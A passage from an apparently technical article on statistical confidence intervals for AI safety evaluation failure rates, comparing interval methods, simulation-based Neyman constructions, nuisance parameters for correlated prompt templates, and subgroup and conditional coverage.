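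| Wald | 9.5% | 63.3% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Wilson | 90.5% | 92.1% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| Jeffreys | 90.5% | 98.2% | 93.5% | about 95% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 90.5% | 92.1% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 96.5% |

The average for the uniform-prior interval is exactly 95%, and no simulation is needed to establish it. Given any particular data set, a 95% credible interval contains the true rate with posterior probability 95%. If nature draws the true rate from the same prior that the analyst used, averaging over all possible data sets must give 95% again:

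P( θ ∈ C(X) ) = E[ P( θ ∈ C(X) | X ) ] = 0.95.

This holds for 3 questions as well as for 3,000. In Bowyer and colleagues' main experiment, the analyst's prior matched the distribution that generated the rates, so the Bayesian interval was certain to do well. The Wilson interval's result is more informative because it was not guaranteed.

The paper also tests what happens when the prior is wrong. It keeps the uniform prior for the analysis but draws the true rates for models that do mostly well or mostly badly. The Bayesian interval then generally does no worse than the Wald interval and often does better, which is a much weaker finding than 95% coverage. This mismatch is usual in safety testing, where developers hope for failure rates near zero.

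Average coverage depends heavily on the mix of failure rates. If true failure rates were spread evenly between 0% and 2% instead of between 0% and 100%, the Wald interval's average coverage with 100 prompts would be about 57%. Neyman's requirement avoids this dependence because it applies to every rate separately.

At very low failure rates, the uniform-prior interval can have zero coverage. With 100 prompts and no failures, its lower limit is 0.025%, and any failures raise that limit, so the interval always misses a true rate of 0.02%. Analysts can fix this by setting the lower limit to 0 when there are no failures, as they usually do for the Jeffreys interval. The error is fairly harmless for a safety claim because it makes the model look slightly worse than it is.

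### Average and worst-case coverage in Arawjo's simulations

Arawjo reports both the average and the lowest coverage for samples of 10 to 100 items. The simulations used twelve pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 data sets for each combination of rate and sample size. Seven of the twelve rates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, so the average coverage puts far more weight on extreme rates than a uniform prior does.

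Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of real models on large benchmarks, treating the score on the full benchmark as the truth. These came from two collections, one pairing 15 models with a benchmark each and the other running six models on up to nine benchmarks. (The paper's main subject is correcting for errors by judge models, a separate problem from the choice of interval.)

| Method | Average, simulated data | Worst case, simulated data | Average, real data |
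|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Bayesian, independent questions | 94.9% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the surprisingly low figure of 16.6%. With 10 prompts and a 2% failure rate, 82% of samples contain no failures, and the Wald and bootstrap intervals miss the true rate in all of them, so their coverage is at most 18%. The Bayesian figure of 81.0% fits the same case. A single failure raises the lower limit of a uniform-prior interval to 2.3%, so the interval covers the 2% rate only in the 82% of samples with no failures.

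More elaborate versions of the bootstrap also fell short of their promised coverage. One that corrects for bias and skewness averaged 82.4% coverage, and one that rescales each resample by its own standard error averaged 74.5%. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100. For pass/fail data, Wilson and Jeffreys performed about equally well, and Arawjo recommends Wilson mainly to keep to non-Bayesian methods.

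Wilson's worst-case coverage of 90.8% is the lowest among the rates Arawjo tried, all of which were at least 2%. Agresti and Coull give a true minimum of 83.8% for 100 trials, at a failure rate of about 0.2%. Adding prompts moves this minimum to a lower rate, roughly 0.18 divided by the number of prompts, but does not raise it. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) covers sample sizes up to 1,000 but no rates below 1%, so it also misses the minimum for most of those sizes.

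Agresti and Coull considered the dip unimportant because it is so narrow. With 100 trials, the Wilson interval's coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of possible rates. But those rates are all close to 0% or 100%, and the widest stretch near 0% runs from about 0.11% to 0.18%, where a developer might hope a well-protected model's failure rate would be. The dip's share of the full range is a poor measure of its importance when nearly all the models of interest are at one end.

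### Which limit is wrong?

An interval that misses the true rate lowers coverage whether it is too high or too low, but a safety claim usually depends on the upper limit. Wilson's dip in coverage comes entirely from the lower limit. One failure in 100 prompts gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.18%. If the true rate is just below that, one or more failures occur 16% of the time, and the whole interval then lies above the true rate. Nobody would approve an unsafe model because of these misses, since they overstate the failure rate.

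Wilson's upper limit is nearly the same as Clopper–Pearson's after either zero or eight failures in 200 prompts. Most of the extra width of the Clopper–Pearson interval for rare failures therefore comes from its smaller lower limit. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit gets Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage with almost no loss of precision.

The Jeffreys interval is riskier after a clean run. With no failures in 200 prompts, its upper limit is 1.25%, well below the one-sided 95% bound of 1.49%. A model with a true failure rate just above 1.25% would produce a clean run 8% of the time, and the interval would then understate that rate. Brown and colleagues suggest using the Clopper–Pearson upper limit when there are no failures. They also suggest setting the Wilson interval's lower limit to about 0.05/n after one failure, which removes its deepest dip in coverage.

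### Is Clopper–Pearson too wide?

Critics of the Clopper–Pearson interval think its coverage guarantee makes it too wide. Agresti and Coull argue that most people who use a 95% interval expect it to be right about 95% of the time over many different problems, and are not thinking of the worst possible rate. They would rather have shorter intervals whose coverage is usually close to 95% than longer ones whose coverage is typically 98% or 99%. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on guaranteed minimum coverage, and say that better exact methods exist even then. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* notes that the interval has remained popular in practice and gives examples from several applied studies.

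Several statisticians disagreed in comments published with Brown and colleagues' article. George Casella objected to any interval whose coverage can fall below its stated level, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta disputed that too much coverage is as bad as too little. They pointed to the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, which is shorter than Clopper–Pearson but whose coverage never falls below 95%. In their comparison with 25 observations, the Blyth–Still–Casella interval was at most 2.5 percentage points longer than the Jeffreys interval.

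Brown and colleagues replied that a difference of 8% to 10% in interval length is not negligible. They also argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so the coverage calculated from them is approximate too, and it makes little sense to insist on "at least 95%". They granted that the binomial model is sometimes accurate enough that this objection no longer holds.

As a compromise, Thomas Santner proposed running a guaranteed method at a slightly lower nominal level. With 50 observations, a level of 93.5% gives an average coverage of about 95% and a minimum of 93.5%. Brown and colleagues thought this was too complicated because it needs a special program to find the right level.

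Their point about approximate models applies strongly to AI evaluations, where prompts are often related and judges make mistakes. But it isn't a reason to prefer Wilson to Clopper–Pearson, because both assume that prompts are independent and share one failure rate. If those assumptions are doubtful, accepting a further shortfall in coverage adds to the possible error.

The guarantee also makes the intervals only modestly wider. In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper–Pearson intervals averaged 23.0 percentage points wide, about 10% wider than Wilson's 20.9. Since width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, an evaluator would need about a fifth more prompts to match Wilson's width. Those extra prompts can be expensive if experts write each one by hand, but they cost little if they already exist and the evaluator only has to run the model on them.

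The better choice depends on how the interval will be used. Wilson suits a research team comparing many models with failure rates between about 10% and 90%, because its coverage there stays close to 95% and its intervals are shorter. Clopper–Pearson suits a developer who must show a regulator that a failure rate is below a limit, since the regulator needs the stated confidence for that particular model, whatever its rate. It is also safer for a red team that wants to prove a model fails at least a certain share of the time, because that claim depends on the lower limit, where Wilson is weakest when failures are rare.

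## How is a confidence set built when the data can only be simulated?

The intervals so far all use the binomial formula for independent prompts, but many evaluations are too complicated for a formula like that. For example, an evaluator might fill 20 attack templates with ten requests each, retry some of the refusals and send borderline responses to a second judge. Working out the probability of every possible result on paper would be very hard, but a short program called a simulator can imitate the whole process and generate artificial data sets for any failure rate the evaluator chooses.

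The Neyman construction still works with a simulator, because it only requires a way to tell which results would be unusual at each candidate value. The simplest approach is to choose a grid of candidate values, simulate perhaps 1,000 evaluations at each, and reject any value at which the real result would fall among the most extreme 5%. This takes 51,000 simulations for one unknown quantity with 51 grid points. With four unknowns and 51 grid points for each, the full grid has almost 6.8 million points and requires about 6.8 billion simulations.

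Likelihood-free frequentist inference needs far fewer simulations than running a separate batch for each parameter value. *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting* (Dalmasso, Izbicki and Lee, 2020) proposed the first version, and Dalmasso and colleagues turned it into a general framework in 2021. The method works because the cutoff between usual and unusual results generally changes smoothly with the parameter, so simulations at a failure rate of 5% also help to locate the cutoff at 5.1%.

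### Learning the cutoff from simulations

The method starts with a test statistic, λ(D; θ), which measures how well a data set D fits a candidate value θ. Higher values mean a better fit. Building a 95% confidence set then takes five steps.

1. Draw a value of θ at random from a distribution that covers every plausible value.
2. Run the simulator at that θ to produce one artificial data set of the same size as the real one.
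3. Compute λ for the artificial data set, using the θ that produced it.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 K times, then use the K pairs of θ and λ to estimate the 5th percentile of λ as a function of θ. Call this estimate Ĉ(θ).
5. Run the real evaluation and keep every θ for which λ(D; θ) ≥ Ĉ(θ).

Step 4 uses quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of an outcome, whereas ordinary regression estimates its average. To find the 5th percentile, the fitting procedure penalises a curve 19 times as heavily for being above a data point as for being the same distance below it. About 5% of the points then fall below the best-fitting curve. The curve can come from a neural network, a set of decision trees or any other flexible model.

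The distribution in step 1 looks like a Bayesian prior, but it affects only how accurately the cutoffs are estimated, as Al Kadhim and colleagues point out. The true cutoff at θ = 5% depends only on how the simulator behaves at 5%, however often the evaluator draws that value. The estimate is most accurate where the draws are densest, so an evaluator who expects low failure rates should draw many low values.

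The evaluator can reuse the learned cutoffs for any later evaluation with the same design, so a developer could test ten models with one set of simulations. Dalmasso and colleagues also describe a version that estimates a p-value for each θ instead of a cutoff. The p-values have to be estimated again for each new data set, and in one of their examples this used 10,000 simulations, while the cutoffs needed 1,000.

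The usual choice of λ is the likelihood ratio, which Feldman and Cousins also use to rank counts. If no formula gives the probabilities in it, a classifier can estimate the ratio. The evaluator trains it on a mixture of observations, half simulated at known values of θ and half drawn from a fixed reference distribution, to tell which kind each observation x is. The classifier's odds that x came from the simulator at θ,

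O(x; θ) = P(simulated at θ | x) / P(reference | x),

are proportional to the probability of x at θ. Multiplying the odds over all the observations and dividing by the highest product at any θ gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio. Dalmasso and colleagues call this statistic ACORE. Their alternative, BFF, divides by an average over θ instead of the maximum.

The confidence set remains valid even if the classifier is badly trained, because the simulations in steps 1 to 4 calibrate the cutoff for whatever statistic the evaluator uses. A poor statistic distinguishes less well between candidate values, so the set is larger than necessary. Dalmasso and colleagues separate three sources of error. Errors in the learned odds and in the numerical maximum or average affect only the size of the set, while errors in the learned cutoffs affect its coverage.

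### How well the learned cutoffs work

In their main test, Dalmasso and colleagues used data from an equal mixture of two bell curves, one centred at θ and the other at −θ, with θ between 0 and 5. They built 90% confidence sets from samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The methods they compared all used the likelihood ratio as the statistic and differed only in the source of the cutoffs.

- The first set of cutoffs came from brute force, with 1,000 simulations at each of 51 grid points.
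- The second came from the chi-square distribution, which Wilks's theorem of 1938 justifies for large samples under certain conditions.
- The third came from quantile regression on 1,000 simulations in total.

The quantile regression and brute force both gave coverage close to 90% at every value of θ and every sample size, but brute force used 51 times as many simulations. The chi-square cutoff gave coverage well below 90% at all three sample sizes, except when the sample was large and θ was near 0.

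That exception is hard to reconcile with theory. In this model, Wilks's theorem should hold when θ is well above 0 and fail at θ = 0, where the two curves merge. The experiment found the reverse, so the way the statistic was computed may have contributed to the chi-square failure. The comparison of 1,000 simulations with 51,000 is more reliable, because both sets of cutoffs were calibrated to the statistic as computed.

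A second experiment compares the learned cutoffs with universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan published in 2020. Universal inference splits the sample in two and estimates the parameter from one half. It then computes how many times more probable the other half is at that estimate than at θ. If θ is the true value, this ratio averages at most 1, so it exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. Rejecting θ only when the ratio is above 20 therefore guarantees 95% coverage at any sample size, without simulations. But the method requires a formula for the likelihood, and a threshold that works for every model is stricter than necessary for most.

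Dalmasso and colleagues applied both methods to samples of 10 observations from bell curves in 10 to 100 dimensions, with a nominal level of 90%. Over 100 repetitions, the learned cutoffs gave coverage between 88% and 91%, and universal inference between 99.3% and 100%. The sets from learned cutoffs were almost as good at excluding wrong values as the exact test, using 5,000 simulations, while universal inference excluded far fewer. (With 100 repetitions, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so 88% is consistent with the nominal level.)

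The advantage shrinks when the evaluator has to learn the statistic as well as the cutoffs. In the same problem, ACORE and BFF kept coverage between 87% and 96% in up to ten dimensions, but from five dimensions up they became much worse at excluding wrong values. Dalmasso and colleagues attributed most of this decline to the crude grid they used to find the maximum or average. An evaluation with one failure rate and one or two other unknowns should mostly avoid this problem.

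### What "finite-sample" means here

The real sample can be as small as a single observation, and the method makes no large-sample approximation about it. The number of simulations, K, is what has to be large. The main theorem in Dalmasso and colleagues holds the real sample size fixed and lets K grow:

P( λ(D; θ) ≤ Ĉ(θ) | θ ) → 0.05 as K → ∞.

A second theorem shows that if the error of the quantile regression shrinks in proportion to K⁻ʳ for some positive r, the gap between the actual and nominal error rates shrinks at the same rate.

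At any finite K, coverage is only approximately 95%, even with brute force. Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 simulations at one value of θ and sets the cutoff so that about 50 of them fall below it. The probability of falling below that cutoff has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a test meant to reject a true value 5% of the time might reject it 3.6% or 6.4% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval has no such error. But simulations usually cost much less than prompts, so an evaluator who wants more accuracy can run more of them.

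The theorem depends on three further conditions. First, the quantile regression must be consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true percentiles as K grows. If the model is too rigid to fit the true cutoff, its estimates won't converge to it, however many simulations are used. Second, the simulator must produce data with the same distribution as the real evaluation. Otherwise, even a perfect cutoff for the simulator guarantees nothing about the real failure rate. Third, the statistic must be continuous, so that no single value has positive probability. Failure counts violate this condition.

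Suppose an evaluator tests a candidate failure rate of 1.4% on 200 independent prompts and rejects it if the number of failures is below the estimated 5th percentile. At that rate, the probability of zero failures is 6.0%, so the true 5th percentile is 0 and the evaluator should accept every count. If the quantile regression returns 0.1 instead, the evaluator rejects the rate whenever there are no failures, and coverage drops from 100% to 94%. More simulations may not fix this, because even a tiny overestimate has the same effect.

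The standard remedy is to break the ties by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each simulated count. The 5th percentile in the example is then 0.84, and overestimating it by 0.1 reduces coverage only from 95% to 94.4%. To avoid randomness in the published result, the evaluator can add 1, rather than a random number, to the real count. The confidence set then includes every rate that at least one random number would have kept, so coverage can only rise.

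When the statistic is a count, ties matter too, and the p-value has to be the probability of a statistic at or below the observed one. Dalmasso and colleagues define it as the probability of a statistic strictly below the observed one, which is equivalent when ties have probability zero. With counts, a run with no failures would then have a p-value of 0 at every failure rate, because no count is below zero, and the confidence set would be empty.

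Al Kadhim and colleagues tried a version of the method on very small counts. Their data came from a 1980s search for neutrons that turn into antineutrons. The search recorded 3 events in the main measurement and 7 in a measurement of the background alone. After training a neural network on ten million simulated examples, they found that coverage was within about 10% of the nominal level and judged the confidence sets accurate. A safety claim would need greater accuracy, since a shortfall of that size would reduce the coverage of a 95% confidence set to about 85%.

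### Nuisance parameters

An evaluator usually wants a confidence set for the failure rate alone, but the simulator may also need other inputs, such as the correlation between related prompts. An unknown quantity that affects the data but is not the target is called a nuisance parameter. It makes the confidence set harder to build because the same result can be unusual for a given failure rate at one value of the nuisance parameter and ordinary at another.

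Write ψ for the nuisance parameter and C(θ, ψ) for the correct cutoff when both values are known. To guarantee coverage whatever ψ is, the evaluator has to use the lowest of these cutoffs,

C(θ) = min over ψ of C(θ, ψ),

and so reject a failure rate only if the data are too unusual for it at every possible ψ. This worst-case rule makes the confidence set larger, and at most values of ψ its coverage is above the nominal level. Finding the minimum can also be slow if there are many nuisance parameters.

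Dalmasso and colleagues describe two popular shortcuts. Profiling finds the ψ that best fits the real data at each θ and uses the cutoff for that value only. Averaging draws ψ at random in the simulations and estimates one cutoff for the whole mixture. Both are quicker and usually give smaller sets, but neither guarantees coverage. The best-fitting ψ used in profiling may be far from the true one, and averaging can produce a cutoff that has the right rejection rate on average over ψ but rejects much too often at some particular ψ.

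Dalmasso and colleagues give an example from particle physics. A detector counts collisions in one region that may contain a signal and in another that contains only background. The target is the strength of the signal, and the background rate and an efficiency factor are nuisance parameters. They first checked coverage in the usual way, with 100 repetitions at one typical setting of all three parameters, and every method seemed valid. They then estimated coverage over the whole range of settings. Averaging undercovered in 4% of the range, sometimes severely, and profiling undercovered slightly in a larger part of it. An evaluator who tests either method at a single plausible setting could easily miss the undercoverage.

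Another way to remove a nuisance parameter ψ is to build a joint confidence set for θ and ψ, then report every θ that the joint set pairs with at least one ψ. This is valid because the reported set contains the true θ whenever the joint set contains the true pair, but the reported set is often wider than necessary. Al Kadhim and colleagues suggest learning a lower confidence level for the joint set that would give exactly the desired level for θ, but they leave the algorithm to future work.

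### Later versions of the method

Cabezas, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Calibration of Statistical Confidence Sets*, obtained a guarantee that holds for any number of simulations. Their method, TRUST, is adapted from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use exchangeability to guarantee bounds on prediction error. TRUST divides the range of θ into regions where the statistic behaves similarly. The cutoff for each region is a percentile of the statistics simulated there, adjusted slightly for their number.

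If the true θ were drawn at random from the same distribution as the simulated values, the real data set and the simulated data sets in its region would be exchangeable. The real statistic would then be equally likely to have any rank among the simulated ones, so it would fall below the adjusted 5th percentile at most 5% of the time. This argument doesn't assume that a regression is accurate, but it does require the evaluator to choose the regions using separate simulations. Cabezas and colleagues skip that step in practice because it didn't improve their results.

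However, this guarantee is weaker than Neyman's because it applies only to the average coverage over each region. In a region from 1% to 3%, coverage might be 99% for a true rate of 1% and 90% for a true rate of 3%. For each value of θ, Cabezas and colleagues prove only that coverage approaches 95% as the number of simulations grows, as in the original method. They also assume a continuous statistic. Failure counts can tie, but ties can only raise the average coverage in a region, so the guarantee still holds. Breaking ties at random would bring the coverage closer to 95%.

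An improved version, TRUST++, combines many divisions of the range. In a two-count physics problem with a nuisance parameter, its coverage differed from that of the ideal worst-case set by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The average difference was 0.8 points for a standard quantile regression and 14.6 points for brute force with the same 10,000 simulations. To gain this accuracy, the default version of TRUST++ gives up the formal guarantee for finite simulations.

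Because the cutoff is constant within each region, the worst case over ψ is the lowest of a short list of numbers. The regions also let Cabezas and colleagues put a confidence interval around each cutoff, which sorts the candidate values into those clearly inside the set, those clearly outside and those still undecided. If many are undecided, the evaluator knows to run more simulations before publishing.

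In *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) start from a Bayesian posterior distribution instead. Scientists increasingly train generative models to produce this distribution directly from data. At best, the resulting credible regions have the right coverage on average over the prior, and their coverage can be poor for unusual objects. Carzon and colleagues use the posterior density as the test statistic, λ, and calibrate it as in steps 1 to 5.

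In one example, a model learned to reconstruct gamma rays from simulated observations of the Crab Nebula. Its 90% credible regions contained the true values 86% of the time for the Crab Nebula, but only 73% of the time for rays from a hypothetical dark-matter source, which tend to have higher energies. After calibration, coverage was close to 90% for every source. The calibrated confidence sets are also the smallest possible on average if the prior matches the real population and the model of the data is right. If the prior is bad, the sets are larger but still have the right coverage.

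The calibration data must come from the same process as the real data, and the evaluator must know the true parameter behind each example. Astronomers can sometimes get such data by observing the same stars with a better instrument. Nobody knows the exact failure rate of a real language model, so an AI evaluator would normally have to calibrate on simulated models and trust the simulator.

The examples in these papers come from physics, astronomy, epidemiology and standard statistical test problems. None of them is an AI evaluation.

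### A design with 20 prompt templates

Suppose an evaluator writes 20 attack templates, makes ten variants of each, and collects one response to each of the 200 prompts. The evaluator wants to estimate the failure rate over the population that the templates and variants represent. Variants of the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so the binomial formula for 200 independent prompts is wrong. The nuisance parameter is the intraclass correlation, ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same template.

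A beta-binomial simulator is a simple model of this design. For a candidate failure rate θ and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1, it computes

a = θ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)/ρ,

draws a separate failure rate for each template from the Beta(a, b) distribution, and then draws ten independent outcomes at that rate. The template rates average θ whatever ρ is. When ρ is 0, every template has the same failure rate. When ρ is 1, each template either always fails or never does.

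To get an upper limit, the evaluator can use the total number of failures as the statistic and reject a candidate rate when the total is too low for it. To calibrate this test, the evaluator draws perhaps 100,000 pairs of θ and ρ, simulates 20 templates for each pair, and adds a random tie-breaker to each total. The evaluator then fits a quantile regression for the 5th percentile, with θ and ρ as inputs. The cutoff for each θ is the lowest value of the fitted curve over all ρ. After the real evaluation, the evaluator adds 1 to the observed total and takes the highest θ whose cutoff is at or below that sum as the upper limit.

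With only two unknowns, a computer can also calculate the probabilities exactly, which is a useful check on the learned cutoffs. The probability of no failures in the whole evaluation, for example, is

[ b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + 9)/(a + b + 9) ]²⁰.

Exact calculation gives these one-sided 95% upper limits.

| Correlation between variants | No failures in 200 | 8 failures in 200 |
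|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent prompts) | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| Unknown (worst case) | 13.9% | 15.0% |

The first four rows apply if the evaluator knows the correlation, and the last row is the guaranteed limit if they don't. When no prompts fail, the guaranteed limit is more than nine times the limit for independent prompts. The worst case is a correlation of 1, where all ten variants of a template have the same outcome, so the evaluation is effectively a test of 20 prompts. The limit of 13.9% is what the zero-failure formula gives for 20 independent prompts. This limit doesn't depend on the beta distribution, because under any distribution of template rates, the probability that all ten variants pass can't exceed the probability that a given variant passes, which is 1 − θ.

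With eight failures, the worst case is a correlation of about 0.87. At a correlation of 1, the total could only be a multiple of ten, and the limit would be 13.9%, lower than the guaranteed 15.0%. An evaluator who checked only the two ends of the range would report a limit that is too low.

Averaging over the correlation lowers the upper limit but loses the guarantee. If the evaluator treats every ρ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the limit after a clean run falls from 13.9% to 6.8%. But if the true failure rate is 7% and the variants of each template always agree, the probability of a clean run is 0.93²⁰, or 23%. The limit is therefore below the true rate 23% of the time, although the guarantee allows at most 5%.

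Profiling is safe when a run has no failures, because the best-fitting correlation at every candidate rate is then 1, which is also the worst case. This reasoning doesn't apply to runs with failures.

Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed a two-step method in 1994 that often gives a tighter limit than the full worst case while keeping the guarantee. The evaluator first uses the data to build a 99% confidence set for the nuisance parameter, then takes the worst case only over the values in that set, allowing an error rate of 4% instead of 5%. The total error rate is still at most 5%, so the final limit is valid. Eight failures suggest a low correlation if they occur in eight different templates and a high one if they all occur in one, a difference the total doesn't show. If the first step ruled out correlations above 0.2, the limit after eight failures would fall from 15.0% to 9.8%.

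After a clean run, the first step can't rule out any value of ρ, because a model that almost never fails will produce no failures whatever the correlation is. The evaluator has to accept the limit of 13.9%, justify a maximum correlation from other evidence before the test, or change the design. With 200 templates and one variant of each, no two prompts would share a template, so there would be no nuisance parameter and a clean run would give a limit of 1.5%.

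For a design this simple, exact calculation or brute-force simulation is a better choice than quantile regression. A grid of 50 failure rates and 50 correlations needs 2.5 million simulations at 1,000 per point, which an ordinary computer can easily run because each simulation is 20 beta draws and 200 coin tosses. Learned cutoffs become worthwhile when the simulator has several more unknowns, such as separate error rates for two judges or a retry rule that depends on earlier responses, because the grid is then too large to simulate at every point.

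## What does it mean for coverage to hold within each prompt subgroup?

In the invented evaluation with 200 prompts, the interval for the overall failure rate is 1.7% to 7.7%. The interval for the 20 prompts in a less common language is 8.7% to 49.1%, so the two don't overlap. The two intervals estimate different rates, so neither is wrong. But a user of that language who saw only the overall result would expect at most about one failure in 13 prompts, while the interval for their language extends to almost one in two.

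The overall interval can have the right coverage for the overall rate but very poor coverage for the subgroup rates. Suppose the true failure rates are 1% for direct requests, 3% for role-play prompts and 25% for prompts in the less common language, and these groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population. The overall rate is then 4%. Over repeated samples of 200 prompts, the Clopper–Pearson interval from the pooled count contains the overall rate about 97% of the time. It contains the role-play rate 89% of the time, the direct-request rate 19% of the time, and the rate for the less common language almost never.

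### Four claims with one name

Statisticians use the term "conditional coverage" for at least four different claims.

| Claim | What stays fixed | What the set should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage at each parameter value | The true failure rate | That failure rate |
| Subgroup coverage | The subgroup | The subgroup's own failure rate |
| Coverage given a feature of the sample | A known feature, such as the number of prompts in each subgroup | The true failure rate |
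| Coverage of a new outcome | The features of a new prompt | The result for that prompt, pass or fail |

Dalmasso and colleagues use "conditional coverage" to mean coverage at each parameter value, which the Neyman construction guarantees. Papers on conformal prediction use it to mean coverage of a new outcome. Even a method that achieves this perfectly does not give a confidence interval for a failure rate, because the guarantee is about a single future result.

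If the parameter is the full list of subgroup rates, θ = (θ₁, …, θ_K), coverage at each parameter value includes coverage for each subgroup. For any one subgroup, the other subgroups' rates are nuisance parameters. As before, the evaluator can build a 95% confidence set for the whole list and report every value of that subgroup's rate that appears in some list in the set. The reported values have at least 95% coverage for that subgroup's rate.

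This argument doesn't work if the parameter is only the overall rate. An overall rate of 4% could come from rates of 4% in every subgroup, or from rates of 1%, 3% and 25% in three subgroups. A method that covers the overall rate in both cases may still miss most of the subgroup rates.

Average coverage across subgroups can meet the target even when coverage in one subgroup is far below it. If nine of ten equally large subgroups have 100% coverage and the other has 50%, the average is 95%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a method with a 5% overall error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with the 5% figure.

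### A separate interval for each subgroup

The simplest way to get subgroup coverage is to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval from each subgroup's own count.

| Prompt subgroup | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 1 of 120 | 0.8% | 0.02% to 4.6% |
| Role-play prompts | 2 of 60 | 3.3% | 0.4% to 11.5% |
| Less common language | 5 of 20 | 25.0% | 8.7% to 49.1% |

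These intervals keep their coverage whatever the size of the subgroup, even if that size is random. Write N_g for the number of prompts in subgroup g and X_g for the number of failures among them. Assume that, once N_g is known, the outcomes in the subgroup are independent and each is a failure with probability θ_g. If N_g = n, then X_g follows the binomial distribution with n trials and rate θ_g, so the Clopper–Pearson guarantee gives

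P( interval contains θ_g | N_g = n ) ≥ 0.95.

This is true for every n, including n = 0, for which the interval is 0% to 100%. Overall coverage is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each n is:

P( interval contains θ_g ) = Σₙ P(N_g = n) × P( interval contains θ_g | N_g = n ) ≥ 0.95.

The evaluator can therefore fix the subgroup sizes in advance or let them vary with the random sample. If 10% of the prompts in the population are in the less common language, a random sample of 200 would usually include between 12 and 29 prompts in that language. The interval would be wider with 12 prompts than with 29, but its coverage would be at least 95% in either case.

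The proof assumes that the subgroup's size is independent of its outcomes. An evaluator who keeps adding prompts in one language until the model fails would violate this assumption. As with the overall rate, the prompts can differ in difficulty if the evaluator draws them at random from the subgroup and collects one response to each. θ_g is then the average failure rate over the subgroup.

A subgroup's failure rate is an average, so it can differ from the rates of smaller groups within it. If the "less common language" subgroup contained equal numbers of prompts in two languages, with failure rates of 5% and 45%, its rate would be 25%, and a valid interval for that rate might contain neither language's rate. An evaluator who cares about each language has to define a subgroup for each one before the test.

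### Coverage given the size of the sample

Separate intervals also have at least 95% coverage conditional on the number of prompts in the subgroup. Coverage at each parameter value doesn't guarantee this, as Cox (1958) showed with a measurement example in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*.

A coin toss decides which of two instruments an experimenter uses to measure an unknown quantity. One has a large standard deviation, σ₁, and the other a much smaller one, σ₂. The experimenter knows which instrument was used and wants to test whether the true value is zero, with a 5% chance of rejecting zero if it is correct. The obvious test rejects zero if the measurement exceeds 1.64 times the standard deviation of the instrument used.

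But if the alternative value is about as large as σ₁, another test has more power on average over the coin toss. It rejects zero above 1.28σ₁ with the imprecise instrument and above 5σ₂ with the precise one. Measurements from the precise instrument almost perfectly separate zero from the alternative, so the strict cutoff barely reduces power. The error rate is about 10% with the imprecise instrument and almost 0% with the precise one, which averages to 5%.

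Cox accepted that this test suits someone who wants only a rule with certain long-run properties, although he doubted that those properties were sensible to want. He called it "surely no good" for someone who wants to know "what we can learn from the data that we have". An experimenter who used the imprecise instrument has a 10% error rate, and that rate is no lower because the coin might have landed the other way.

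An evaluator could make the same trade with prompts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a subgroup gets 20 prompts or 200. Reporting 92% intervals for the small sample and 98% intervals for the large one gives 95% coverage overall. These intervals are also about 4% shorter on average than 95% intervals for both, by the normal approximation. But when the subgroup gets 20 prompts, the interval labeled 95% has only 92% coverage.

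Cox's remedy is to calculate probabilities only over samples that match the actual one on every feature that doesn't help distinguish between parameter values. Ronald Fisher had called such a feature an ancillary statistic. The choice of instrument is ancillary, and so is the number of prompts in each subgroup if the mix of prompts is unrelated to the failure rates. Another of Cox's examples is ordinary regression, where analysts treat the values of the explanatory variable as fixed even if they arose by chance.

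### Relevant subsets and the frequentist reply

Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, turned this kind of criticism into a formal test, which Casella, in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, explains in its later form. A set A of possible data sets is a negatively biased relevant subset for a 95% method if there is some fixed ε > 0 such that

P_θ( θ ∈ S(X) | X ∈ A ) ≤ 0.95 − ε for every θ.

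Someone who saw that the data were in A could then bet that the interval misses the true parameter, at the odds implied by 95% confidence, and would make money in the long run whatever the parameter's value. Under the trade described above, samples of 20 prompts would form such a subset if their intervals had 92% coverage at every failure rate.

A more extreme example, adapted from one by Debabrata Basu that Casella quotes, has exactly 95% coverage without using any data. An evaluator draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.05, the evaluator reports a failure rate below 1%. If it is above 0.95, the evaluator reports a rate of 1% or more. Otherwise, the evaluator reports a range of 0% to 100%. Whatever the true rate is, the reported set misses it 5% of the time. But in the 10% of cases where the set is informative, it is right only half the time, and anyone can recognise those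 cases from the report.

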